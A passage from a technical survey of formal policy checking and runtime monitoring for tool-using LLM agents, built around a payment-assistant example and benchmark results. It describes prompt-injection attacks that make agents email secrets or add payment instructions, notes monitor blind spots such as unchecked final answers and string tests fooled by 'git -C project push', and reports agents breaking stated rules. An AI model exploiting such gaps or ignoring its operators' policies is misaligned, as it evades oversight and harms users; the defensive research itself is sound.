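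The developer's attention is the weak point here. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who receive too many confirmation requests get used to approving them. A solver can help by checking whether a proposal goes beyond what the organisation has already accepted.

NVIDIA lists formal policy verification among OpenShell's features. The contributor zredlined (2026) submitted the policy prover's code in April, along with a test in which the prover detected a way for data to leave the sandbox and a way around a write restriction. OpenShell's developers have also tried out a containment check, which compares a proposed rule with a ceiling, a separate policy that sets the maximum permissions an agent may ever receive. Comparing the rule with the current policy would not help, because every request for a new permission exceeds that policy.

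Suppose the ceiling lets the payment assistant read the household account's statements from the bank's server, and the agent proposes a rule that covers the bank's whole accounts section. A request *x* has five fields: the program that makes it, the server, the port, the method and the path. GET is the method for reading, and POST usually submits something.

| Field | Ceiling | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
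| Program | assistant | assistant |
| Server | bank | bank |
| Port | 443 | 443 |
| Method | GET | GET |
| Path | /accounts/household/statements/ and one name | /accounts/ and anything after it |

The query is whether some *x* exists such that

proposal allows *x*, and ceiling does not allow *x*

The first four fields are identical in both policies, so if the proposal allows a request, only its path can put it outside the ceiling. The solver looks for a path that begins with /accounts/ but does not point to a household statement. It might return a GET request for /accounts/savings/owner. The developer can then decide whether the assistant should be able to read the details of the savings account.

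If the agent had asked only for /accounts/household/statements/october, the solver would have to find a path that matches that statement but is not a household statement. No such path exists, so the solver would return "unsatisfiable", which means the proposal fits under the ceiling. If the agent had asked for POST as well as GET on the October statement, the solver would return a POST request, because the ceiling allows only GET.

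The check is only as accurate as its model of the policy language. Suppose the ceiling also contains an exception that bars the assistant from reading the annual tax statement. A prover that ignores exceptions would wrongly approve a proposal to read that statement. OpenShell's trial version did not yet model rules that remove permissions, and it reported policies with such rules as unsupported instead of approving them.

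Proving that a proposed set of permissions fits within the ceiling doesn't establish that either is safe. The ceiling may be too generous, or the agent may not need the permissions it requests.

### Proving that a skill stays within its declared capabilities

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The payment assistant might load a skill for handling invoices, with a script that extracts the amount and the payee. The skill comes with a manifest that declares its capabilities, such as reading files and calling the payment tool. Before trusting the skill, the operator wants a proof that it never uses a capability the manifest doesn't declare.

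Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes a way to produce a proof without predicting the model's behaviour. He treats the model as an adversary that may request any tool call at any time. The proof assumes nothing about the model's training or the text it has read, so it still holds if a prompt injection takes over the model completely. It does assume that the runtime, the software that carries out the agent's requests, intercepts every tool call. He treats the scripts differently because they are ordinary programs, which a tool can analyse in advance. Metere combines three methods.

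**Analysing the scripts.** The analyser works through each script using summaries of values instead of actual values. For example, it might summarise a file path as "anything in the invoices folder". It records every effect the script could have under those summaries, repeating each loop until the summaries stop changing. The resulting list may include effects that never happen, but it should include every effect that can. If the invoice script contains a call that fetches a web page, the list includes network access, which the manifest does not declare, so the skill fails. The skill also fails if a script builds and executes new code while it runs, because the analyser assumes that code could do anything.

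**Restricting the model's calls.** All tool calls pass through a single function in the runtime. Metere gives that function a refinement type, which is an ordinary data type with a condition attached. Here the condition is that the call's capability appears in the manifest. The compiler rejects the runtime's code if it could pass the function a call that breaks this condition. The model's requests aren't known at compile time, so the code must still test each one, and the type ensures that no part of the code skips the test.

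An SMT solver searches for a session in which something in the outside world changes without a matching approved call in the log. It covers sessions up to a fixed length, typically about 100 calls. For longer sessions, Metere relies on periodic checks by the runtime.

Under Metere's composition theorem, a skill that passes all three stays within its declared capabilities in every session the runtime admits, provided the runtime also makes its periodic check. The theorem as written is too strong, because his definition of staying within the declared capabilities counts every call the model requests, including those the runtime refuses. A model that may request anything can violate this definition by requesting an undeclared capability, even though the runtime blocks the call. The proof does support the narrower conclusion that no undeclared capability ever takes effect, which is what an operator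 needs.

Even so, the guarantee covers only the kinds of action an agent takes, not their content. If the manifest declares the sending of email, the agent can send any email to anyone without breaking the guarantee, so the proof does not enforce P1. Metere also calculates that a hijacked model can leak at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits through each call, where |D| is the number of capabilities the skill declares. For ten capabilities, that is about 3.5 bits. But the calculation counts only which capability the call uses, and the body of a single email can hold a whole tax return.

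Metere's published prototype is simpler than the theory. It scans scripts for known patterns, so it can miss an effect that a script produces in an unfamiliar way. The dispatching function raises an error when a call falls outside the manifest, instead of relying on a refinement type. The prototype has no SMT solver and instead tries every possible sequence of calls, about 214 million for ten capabilities and eight calls. At 100 calls the number would have more than a hundred digits, so the prototype can search only short sessions. All 53 of its tests pass, but they do not show that the theorems hold for the prototype.

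These gaps matter because Metere's framework requires human approval less often when a skill has a higher verification level, so a skill that wrongly passes verification loses some of the supervision that might have caught the error.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof can also cover the order of an agent's steps, if the developer has laid them out in advance. AgentProof, one of the systems in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, extracts the graph of steps from an agent's code and checks every path through it. For the payment assistant, it could check that no path reaches a payment without the user's approval. Among 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a policy requiring human approval. The check takes under a second for graphs of up to 5,000 steps. But many agents decide their next step as they go, and a proof about a fixed graph does not cover steps missing from the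 graph.

Proofs also do not cover effects that the formal model leaves out. Metere acknowledges that a model can disclose sensitive information in an ordinary reply, without calling a tool. His proof still holds in that case, because the disclosure uses no capability.

A proved rule, like a reference monitor, can produce the wrong decision when the facts it relies on are wrong. Oracle's *From AI Assistance to Governed AI Action* gives the example of a rule that nobody may terminate a production server without an approved change request. If the inventory lists a production server as a test machine, the rule lets an agent terminate it without one, even though any proof about the rule is still correct.

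Finally, the policy may not cover what goes wrong. Kumar and Jha imagine an assistant at a financial firm that reads the news and drafts emails to clients, which a manager reviews and sends. An attacker plants an instruction in a news story, and the assistant adds a line to a draft telling the client to wire money to a certain account at once. The busy manager sends it. The assistant used only its permitted tool, so a proof that it stays within its permissions would still have held.

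Kumar and Jha say that the missing rule could have been expressed and enforced. The rule is that material from the news feed may inform a summary but may not produce content that recommends an action. Writing it down would certainly have helped, but enforcing it is harder than they suggest, because a program would have to recognise a recommendation in ordinary prose and know that it came from the news feed. Recognising a recommendation requires a fallible judgement about meaning, as does the test for personal data in P1, and no proof about the rule can make that judgement reliable.

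## Rule languages that decide each tool call

While the assistant runs, the gate must apply the policy to one tool call at a time, without a noticeable delay. The rule language determines what the gate can consider. Some rules use only the proposed call, some also use a record of the run, and some can trace where the call's values came from.

### The parts of a rule

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a small language in which every rule has a trigger, a check and a response. A rule for the payment assistant, adapted from one of their examples, could be:

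```
rule @check_new_payee
trigger Transfer
check
    !is_known_payee
    amount_over(100)
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The trigger names the event that activates the rule, which can be an action the agent is about to take, a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of the task. The check lists predicates that must all be true for the rule to fire, and the exclamation mark means "not". The grammar has no "or", so a developer who wants a question about every new payee and every large payment writes two rules. The predicates are ordinary Python functions. AgentSpec connects to LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, and steps in before a tool runs, after it returns a result and when the agent finishes.

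Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay 240 pounds to a plumber she has never paid before.

1. The model proposes a transfer, with the plumber as payee and 240 as the amount.
2. AgentSpec intercepts the call before LangChain runs it and finds the rule with the matching trigger.
3. It evaluates the predicates. The plumber is not a known payee, and 240 is more than 100, so both conditions hold.
4. It shows the user the proposed transfer and waits.
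5. If she approves, the transfer goes ahead. If she refuses, the run ends.

In the formal semantics, a refusal ends the whole run, so if she had also asked the assistant to file the invoice, it would stay unfiled. If the plumber had charged 80 pounds, the second predicate would have been false and the payment would have gone through without a question.

AgentSpec has three other responses, and each would treat the transfer differently.

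| Response | What happens to the 240-pound transfer |
|---|---|
| user_inspection | The user approves it or ends the run |
| llm_self_examine | The model receives a notice of the violation and proposes another action |
| invoke_action | AgentSpec runs an action the developer chose in advance |
| stop | The run ends |

Self-examination is the weakest of the four responses against an attacker, because it relies on a model that may have followed a planted instruction to correct itself. It is safe only if the gate also checks the model's new proposal. A rule that fires after each successful transfer could use the response that invokes an action to send the confirmation that P4 requires.

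### How AgentSpec performed in tests

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. For the coding agent, they used RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 risky instructions split evenly into 25 categories, and wrote one rule per category. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. Acting as the user, Wang and colleagues then inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 that they judged harmless to run.

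According to the abstract, AgentSpec prevents unsafe executions in over 90% of cases, but the rules flagged only 333 of 422 programs, or 79%. The difference probably comes from two categories in which the rules flagged nothing. The agent's programs there turned out not to contain the fault that the instruction had asked for. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. Most of the other unflagged programs are in the side-channel vulnerabilities category, where the rules flagged 3 of 25.

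This test favours the rules in two ways. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for the same categories of risk that they tested. The test set contains no ordinary programming tasks, so it doesn't measure the rate of false blocks (permitted actions that the gate stops) in everyday work. The result also depends on a careful reader at the inspection step.

The test of household robots included safe tasks as well as 250 hazardous instructions, such as filling a mug with water and pouring it onto a laptop. It used 12 rules. One of them, which stops the robot from pouring onto anything that is not on a list of things that may get wet, covered 96 of the hazardous instructions. Without the rules, the robot carried out hazardous tasks in nine of the ten categories, and up to 79% of those in a category. With the rules, it carried out none, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

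Wang and colleagues took their driving rules from an earlier project on Apollo, an autonomous driving system. One rule changes the car's following, yielding and overtaking distances when another vehicle comes within ten metres. They report full compliance with traffic law, but in only eight scenarios. Because the rules adjust a motion planner rather than decide on a language model's tool calls, the results are weak evidence about how well rules would control an assistant with access to a bank account.

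Evaluating the predicates took 2.83 milliseconds on average for the coding agent, whose runs lasted 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, whose runs lasted 9.82 seconds. These figures exclude the time a user takes to answer or a model takes to re-examine itself.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, now several generations old, write the rules. They gave it a tenth of the coding and household cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest. For driving, they gave it only the laws.

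| Agent | Rules written by o1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 25 | 87.26% of risky cases caught |
| Household | 10 | 95.56% of risky cases caught |
| Driving | 6 | 5 of 8 scenarios without a violation |

The household figure is uncertain because the paper describes it inconsistently. The abstract gives 95.56% as the precision (the share of flagged tasks that were hazardous) and 70.96% as the recall (the share of hazardous tasks that the rules flagged). But the results section describes 95.56% as the share of hazardous tasks caught, which would make it the recall. The rules therefore missed about 29% of hazardous tasks if the abstract is right, or about 4% if the results section is right.

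Given the guideline "do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Another of its rules did not classify a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat. In the driving test, o1's rule limited the car's speed in bad weather only in the fast lane. The abstract of the conference version, *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2026), repeats the driving figures of full compliance when the rules were hand-written and compliance in five of eight scenarios when o1 wrote them.

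### Rules that see only the proposed call

The simplest rules decide from the call itself and a few facts about who is making it. Progent, a system that Shi and colleagues published in 2025, works this way and restricts which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. So do general policy engines that companies already use for their other software, such as Amazon's Cedar and Open Policy Agent, whose language is called Rego. In Cedar, a limit on single transfers would be

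```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when { context.amount > 500 };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the resource is what the action affects, and the context holds any other details the harness supplies. The decision depends only on the request and the stored facts about the principal and resource. This makes such rules fast and easy to test, and lets a solver analyse them before deployment. For the same reason, the rule above cannot enforce the daily cap in P2.

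A developer can work around this by having the harness keep the running total and pass it to Cedar in the context. The Cedar rule then compares the total with the cap, but an analysis of the rule will not find counting mistakes in the harness.

AgentSpec allows something similar. Its predicates receive the trace so far, so a Python function called over_daily_cap could add up the day's transfers. The rule would look as simple as before, but anyone reviewing it would also have to read the function.

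### Rules with a memory

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes FORGE, a system whose rules can refer to earlier events. In one demonstration, a coding agent may push changes to a shared repository only if a security scan has passed after every edit. Scanning before editing does not satisfy the rule, because the scan must depend on the edited version.

That rule would let the agent edit thousands of lines before its first scan, so a second rule adds up the size of all edits that no passing scan has covered. Once the total is over 1,000 lines, the gate refuses further edits until a scan passes.

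The total leaves out the edit that the agent is proposing, the same mistake as in the first draft of the rule for P2. With 900 unscanned lines, the rule would still allow an edit of 5,000 more. The mistake does little harm here, since the agent still cannot push unscanned code. Ray's method cannot analyse this rule, because it only handles rules whose counters never fall, and the total falls when a scan passes.

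FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a language from database research. Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so for a rule such as "no more than five emails an hour" the developer has to keep track of timestamps. Temporal formulas, which monitors evaluate over a run, suit such rules better.

### Rules over provenance

Neither the call nor a running total includes an account number's provenance, the record of where it came from. A transfer of 240 pounds to account 7731 looks the same whether the user typed the account number or a stranger put it in an email.

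FORGE records it in a graph. Every message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an edge connects two events if the first may have influenced the second. Rules can then follow the edges backwards from a proposed action. A policy for the assistant might contain these three rules, of which the first two come from the paper and the third adapts it to payments:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
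Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- Transfer(a), Tainted(a), not KnownPayee(a).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on another tainted event. The gate denies a transfer if it is tainted and the user does not already know the payee.

Suppose one agent reads the user's email and a second makes the payments.

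| Event | Depends directly on | Tainted? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user asks for the plumber's invoice to be paid | none | no |
| 2. The reading agent searches the inbox | 1 | no |
| 3. The inbox returns a stranger's email with "new bank details" | 2 | yes, untrusted input |
| 4. The reading agent sends the payment agent a summary | 1, 2, 3 | yes, through 3 |
| 5. The payment agent proposes a transfer to the new account | 4 | yes, through 4 |

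Event 5 is a tainted transfer to an unknown payee, so the gate denies it. A rule that looked back only one step would reach the other agent's message but not the stranger. The second rule is recursive, defining "tainted" partly in terms of itself, so it follows a chain of any length, including one that crosses several agents. Datalog still always reaches an answer because its set of facts is finite.

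FORGE cannot detect which parts of its input a model used, so it treats each message the model writes as dependent on everything in that input. While a stranger's email is in an agent's input, every action the agent takes is tainted, including the rent payment the user asked for. The exception for known payees allows the rent payment, but it also lets an injected email trigger a payment to the landlord that the user didn't ask for.

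"Tainted" is an information-flow label, a mark on data that passes to anything derived from it. It is an integrity label, meaning that it records whether the data is trustworthy. Confidentiality labels record who may see the data. The paper's main example uses one label of each kind to block an email to an outsider only if the email depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data, the combination an attacker needs to steal data.

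An older scheme, which Bell and LaPadula designed in the 1970s for military computers, gives people and files clearance levels. The agent may not read anything above its own level or write to anyone below it. FORGE implements the second rule by comparing the recipient's clearance with the agent's and ignores the content of the email, so an agent with top-secret clearance could not send an outsider even harmless information.

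*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* compared these policies on an agent running GPT-4.1-mini. The agent had to summarise a document containing a fake compliance audit notice, which told it to email secret merger plans to an outside address. With only a warning in its prompt, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. Under the combined label policy, and under the clearance policy at two different levels, it never sent them, and it completed a legitimate email task in every trial. Average run time rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1. Five trials of one attack are enough to show that the mechanism works, but too few to estimate how often it would fail.

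A larger test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. The test covered 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, each run five times, with the older GPT-4o as the agent. All four configurations below repeat the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

| Enforcement | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
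|---|---|---|
| None beyond the repeated request | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model selects the permitted tools | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE with strict labels | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE with provenance of each argument | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The strict policy comes from FIDES, an earlier system, and forbids consequential actions once the context contains anything untrusted, so it also blocks most ordinary work. The provenance policy instead checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its target comes from an acceptable source. It nearly doubles the number of completed tasks with almost the same protection. A developer who can accept 3% of attacks succeeding might still prefer to select the tools in advance, because that leaves the assistant more useful.

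The clearest test across agents used MALADE, in which several agents look up drug data from the US Food and Drug Administration. The policy required each agent to obtain approval in its current session before looking up data, and approval from another session did not count. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorised lookups in 15 trials. With FORGE, they made none. Refused agents received the reason, registered for approval and tried again, and every trial still produced the right answer. The rule ensures that approval comes before the lookup, but not that the approval is carefully considered.

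When FORGE enforced policies that the agents already had in their prompts, success on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The gate's median decision time was below a millisecond, even with 32 agents running at once.

### Defaults and conflicts

Most proposed calls match no rule, so the default determines whether they run. AgentSpec allows them, while Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits. FORGE leaves the choice to whoever deploys it, and the wrong default can make a sound set of rules useless. The clearance policy contains only rules that allow calls, so with a default of "allow" it would block nothing. The combined label policy contains only a rule that denies calls, so with a default of "deny" it would block every tool call.

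Rules can also conflict. Suppose one rule allows any transfer to a known payee and another denies any transfer above the daily cap. If the assistant proposes paying a known plumber more than the cap, both rules apply. In both FORGE and Cedar, a denial always wins. An administrator can therefore add a prohibition without reading all the existing permissions, because a prohibition can never allow a call that was previously denied. But nobody can create an exception to a denial by adding a permission. The exception for known payees had to go inside the rule that denies tainted transfers, because a separate permission would have had no effect.

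Conflicts are harder to settle in AgentSpec, whose responses go beyond allowing and denying. Its semantics apply the response of every rule that fires but don't specify an order between rules. Suppose one rule's response is to stop and another's is to invoke an action that notifies the bank. Read literally, the semantics make "stop" replace the latest action with the end of the run, so if "stop" comes second, it replaces the notification. If "stop" comes first, the notification follows the end of the run and becomes the latest action, so the agent carries on. Developers should rank the responses themselves, for example by letting "stop" override everything else.

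### When a predicate gives no answer

A predicate may also fail to return, perhaps because the directory of payees is offline. In AgentSpec's semantics, every predicate is either true or false. If the surrounding software treats a failure as false, the result depends on how the developer phrased the condition. In the rule for new payees, a failed is_known_payee counts as false, so "not known" is true and the user gets a question before a large payment. If the developer had written the equivalent is_new_payee instead, the failure would make the condition false and the payment would go through without a question.

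Datalog has the same difficulty, because it treats any fact it cannot derive as false. A rule that denies an action unless it finds an approval will deny it when the approval record is missing, but a rule that denies emails containing secrets will let an email through when the test for secrets has not produced an answer. Cedar skips any rule whose evaluation raises an error, so a rule that forbids an action has no effect if it fails. The safer design treats failure as a third possible answer and blocks the call, but then an attacker who can take the directory offline can stop all payments.

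FORGE deals with one cause of missing facts by making the gate wait to decide until the graph contains everything the proposed action depends on. But if a single instrumented function starts several tasks at once, the graph may still be incomplete when the gate consults it.

### Harm that the rules let through

Given the same rules, call and predicate answers, the gate always gives the same verdict, whatever the model has read, so an attacker cannot change the verdict on a call by persuading the model. However, some output never reaches the gate. In the AgentDojo test, once blocked attempts were no longer counted as successes, all the remaining attacks worked through the agent's final written answer, which the gate did not check.

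The guarantee in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* also requires the facts its rules use to be accurate. That is hard to ensure even when the facts come from simple text tests. The rule against pushing unscanned code recognises a push by looking for "git push" in the command, but "git -C project push" also pushes code and doesn't contain that exact text. As printed, the rule also accepts a scan as passed if the letters PASS appear anywhere in its output, so a failed scan that quotes a line containing PASSWORD would count as passed.

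Tests of meaning are even less reliable. In another demonstration, a manager's agent asked a user's personal agent when the user was free. The first reply mentioned medical appointments and stress over a failed pitch. FORGE used a language model to check whether the reply gave reasons for the user's absence, blocked it, and received a second version that contained only times. According to the paper, the checking model could miss a cleverly worded reason, and nobody has measured how often this would happen under attack. A check that uses a language model may also give different verdicts on the same reply.

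Other harm comes from combinations of calls that the rules are right to permit individually. A running total catches payments split to stay under a threshold, but other combinations involve no amounts to add up. Suppose the assistant saves a medical letter in a shared folder and, a week later, emails the plumber a link to the folder to show him photographs of a leak. The email itself contains nothing private, and the letter's label doesn't reach it unless the graph connects the two sessions.

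Someone has to anticipate each such combination, and each new tool, before a rule can cover it. If the developer gives the assistant a way to set up standing orders, a rule triggered by Transfer will not apply to them. Under a default of "allow", a planted email could then get the assistant to set up a monthly payment to a stranger. Under a default of "deny", the gate would block both that payment and a standing order for the rent until someone writes a rule that distinguishes them. Conseca, another system, has a language model write a new policy for each task. FORGE does not, because the generated policy may not be the one the user would have wanted.

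## Monitors that check the history of a run

A user may approve one deletion and not another, and the two tool calls can be identical. To tell them apart, a gate needs a record of what happened earlier in the run. Temporal logic has built-in operators for order and time, so a developer can write the approval requirement as a formula and have a general-purpose monitor keep track of the earlier events.

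### Temporal formulas on a finite trace

Temporal logic traditionally describes endless sequences of events, but an assistant's run comes to an end. On a finite trace, □ means "at every point from now to the end of the run", and ◇ means "at some point from now to the end". P4, which requires a confirmation after every payment, becomes

□(pay → ◇confirm)

This formula is either true or false once the run is over, but its value can change during the run. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) therefore uses four verdicts: permanently satisfied, permanently violated, satisfied for now and violated for now. If a payment has no confirmation yet, P4 is violated for now, and the violation becomes final if the run ends there. An email after a revocation violates P3 permanently, because the trace then has a bad prefix.

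Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds variables that stand for particular objects, and limits on elapsed time. The policy "every destructive action on an object needs an earlier approval for that object" becomes

□ ∀o (destroy(o) → ◆approve(o))

Here ∀o means "for every object o", and ◆ means "now or at some earlier point". If the trace counts time in hours, ◆[0,24] requires an approval from the last 24 hours.

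### What a monitor stores

Suppose the assistant tidies a mailbox under the 24-hour version of this policy, and a gate blocks any deletion that would violate it.

| Hour | Event | Approvals stored afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | user approves deleting "receipts" | receipts: 0 | |
| 1 | user approves deleting "drafts" | receipts: 0, drafts: 1 | |
| 2 | assistant proposes deleting "receipts" | receipts: 0, drafts: 1 | allow |
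| 3 | assistant proposes deleting "invoices" | receipts: 0, drafts: 1 | block (no approval) |
| 30 | assistant proposes deleting "drafts" | none | block (approval 29 hours old) |
| 31 | user approves deleting "drafts" | drafts: 31 | |
| 32 | assistant proposes deleting "drafts" | drafts: 31 | allow |

The monitor keeps only the time of the latest approval for each folder, because if any approval falls within the last 24 hours, the latest one does. It can also discard approvals older than 24 hours, so its memory use depends on how many folders the user has approved in the past day, not on the length of the run. Without the time limit, it would have to store every approved folder until the run ended.

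Under this formula, an approval can be used more than once. If the developer wrote the same formula for invoices, one approval would let the assistant pay the same invoice twice. She can prevent this by adding the condition that the invoice has not been paid since its last approval, which MFOTL can also express.

### Checking calls as the model writes them

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, which checks each tool call while the model is still generating its response. In Agent-C's language, the rule about invoices would be

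```
Before(transfer(invoice=i), True, approve(invoice=j), i == j)
```

The rule requires an approval for invoice *i* before any transfer for that invoice. True means that the rule covers every transfer, and the developer could replace it with a condition. Agent-C's trace contains only tool calls, so the approval must appear as a tool call. If the model can make that call itself, the rule guarantees the order of the calls but not that the user agreed.

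When the model proposes a transfer, Agent-C works as follows:

1. It looks up any stored facts that the rules mention, such as who owns an account.
2. It adds the proposed call to a copy of the trace.
3. It asks the solver Z3 whether any continuation of that trace could satisfy all the rules.
4. If one could, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

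The third step tests whether the call would create a bad prefix. Agent-C also discards the call if the solver reaches no answer, so a hard formula can cause false blocks but not misses. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can resume generation from the point where the tool's name began. Commercial providers don't expose the necessary probabilities, so with their models Agent-C requests a whole new response. After a set number of failures, it records an error, which appears in the model's context at its next step.

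Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows keeps the trace compliant, and that every run that ends normally satisfies the rules. A run that stops with an unmet obligation ends in an error state. Because P4 is not a safety property, Agent-C reports a missing confirmation but cannot prevent one.

They tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customers who contact a shop or an airline, and added 34 tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. The results for two commercial models, both from 2025, were:

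| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with it | Utility without | Utility with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Open-weight models averaged 37.8% conformance unguarded, 82.3% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. The theorem already guarantees full conformance with the encoded rules, so the rise in utility is more informative. Utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes while complying with the policy. Part of the rise may come from tasks that the agent could already complete, but only by violating the policy, so they did not count.

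In one case, a customer demanded a refund to her PayPal account, although she had paid by card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund despite instructions in its prompt. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the matter to a human. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formula only checks whether the payment method's identifier contains "gift_card", so as printed it would also allow a refund to somebody else's gift card.

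### Finding the call that broke a rule

The written instructions in a skill often contain rules. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) translates these rules into temporal policies and checks whole runs against them. In its main example, a task for a self-driving car, one skill estimates how the camera moved, and another uses the estimate to mark moving objects in a video. Each call looked correct, but the agent validated only the final output and never the estimate it depended on.

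VIGIL turns every tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status and an output. Its policy language has six temporal forms, among them absence (this never happens), precedence (this happens only after that) and response (that must follow this). A variable can tie two events to the same value. A rule that the assistant must verify an account number before paying into it would be

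prec(transfer with account = x, verify with account = x)

Verifying the plumber's account then does not permit a transfer to a stranger's.

VIGIL applies the rule by giving a solver the recorded events and one condition for each event. For a transfer to account 7731, the condition is that an earlier event verified account 7731. If none did, the condition contradicts the record. The solver then returns a smallest set of conditions that cannot hold, which identifies the offending call because each condition belongs to one event. A runtime that submits each call before carrying it out can block that call. Obligations that a later step could still meet can't be checked until the run ends.

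Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, translates the skill's text into the policy language, and ordinary software does the rest. The model's prompt includes samples of text from the run, so hostile text in those samples could perhaps influence the policy. Li and colleagues suggest storing each skill's translated policy to save time. This would also keep later runs from changing the policy.

They labelled 152 recorded runs by hand and compared four systems on them.

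| System | Violating runs caught (of 72) | Benign runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The comparison's design favours VIGIL. The test set includes only violations whose responsible events the labeller could identify from the trace, and AgentSpec's rules covered the pending action without added memory, although its predicates can read earlier events. VIGIL's false alarms came from the translation step. In one case, a skill restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the translated policy omitted the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged a change to a single appointment.

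In a second test, on 216 runs with skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, of which 34 were real violations. For example, a Databricks skill required the agent to stop if its command-line tool was out of date. The agent's version check failed, but it issued Databricks commands anyway. Dummy programs replaced the real commands, so the test shows which calls VIGIL would have blocked. On the labelled set, a check took 4.38 seconds per run. The solver took 0.27 seconds of that, and the translation took most of the rest.

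### Obligations that are still pending

ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, also deals with actions the agent has yet to take. It expresses each policy as an assume-guarantee contract, a promise that a component delivers a property whenever an assumption holds. For refunds, the contract might assume that the company's policy service supplies valid authorisations and guarantee that the agent never refunds more than the authorised amount.

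ContrAgent stores the part of each formula that remains to be satisfied, so it does not reread the trace at every call. P3 starts as □(revoke → □¬send). Once the user revokes access, the monitor also has to maintain □¬send, and a proposed email reduces that to "false", which counts as a violation. ContrAgent keeps totals, such as the one in P2, in separate counters. The time per check therefore does not grow with the length of the run. On AgentDojo it was 0.16 milliseconds per call.

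By default, ContrAgent blocks a call that violates a contract. A contract can instead redirect the call to a safe alternative or escalate it to a human. The agent receives a message that names the contract, gives the reason and, where possible, suggests a next step, such as checking the refund policy first.

ContrAgent prompts the agent to meet pending obligations. If a contract requires a confirmation as the very next action after a payment, ContrAgent prompts for it immediately and rejects any other action. If the confirmation may come at any time, as in P4, ContrAgent lists the outstanding obligations when the session is ending. Prompting makes compliance more likely, but the agent can still stop without confirming, in which case the contract fails.

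Two such policies can also conflict. If the assistant pays the plumber and the user then revokes access, P4 requires a confirmation and P3 forbids sending one. ContrAgent looks for conflicts before deployment by checking whether some trace satisfies all the contracts together. A run without payments satisfies them all, so ContrAgent would report no conflict. But at the end of the run described above, it would request the confirmation and then block it.

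Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent live on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with explicit procedures. They ran an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of the seven domains. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that it did not carry out.

| Control | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
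| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety under prompting fell to 45%, while safety with ContrAgent stayed at 98%. Success with ContrAgent fell to 68%, since a monitor cannot make the agent more capable. The contracts did worse on recorded runs, catching 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs from 23 models and only 55% of the 95 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to requirements that the contracts did not cover. These catch rates are hard to reconcile with the 98% safety in live runs, though the two tests may have used different tasks.

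In a replay of AgentDojo runs from 22 models, ContrAgent would have cut the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. For that test, the contracts' lists of legitimate recipients came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a deployed assistant would not have.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Policies that a developer writes for one benchmark may not work elsewhere. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, therefore tested five generic ones on attacks that other researchers had recorded. Each requires an earlier approval for one class of action:

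- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data out
- changing a device or a setting

The recordings came mainly from AgentDojo and STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which a chain of harmless-looking calls ends in a harmful one. A program sorted the tools into classes by words in their names, such as "delete" or "transfer", and a monitor checked the resulting events. According to the abstract, all the recordings went through MonPoly, an existing monitor for MFOTL, without modification. The method section confirms this clearly only for STAC and some timed policies.

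| Recorded runs | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| STAC chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Benign AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

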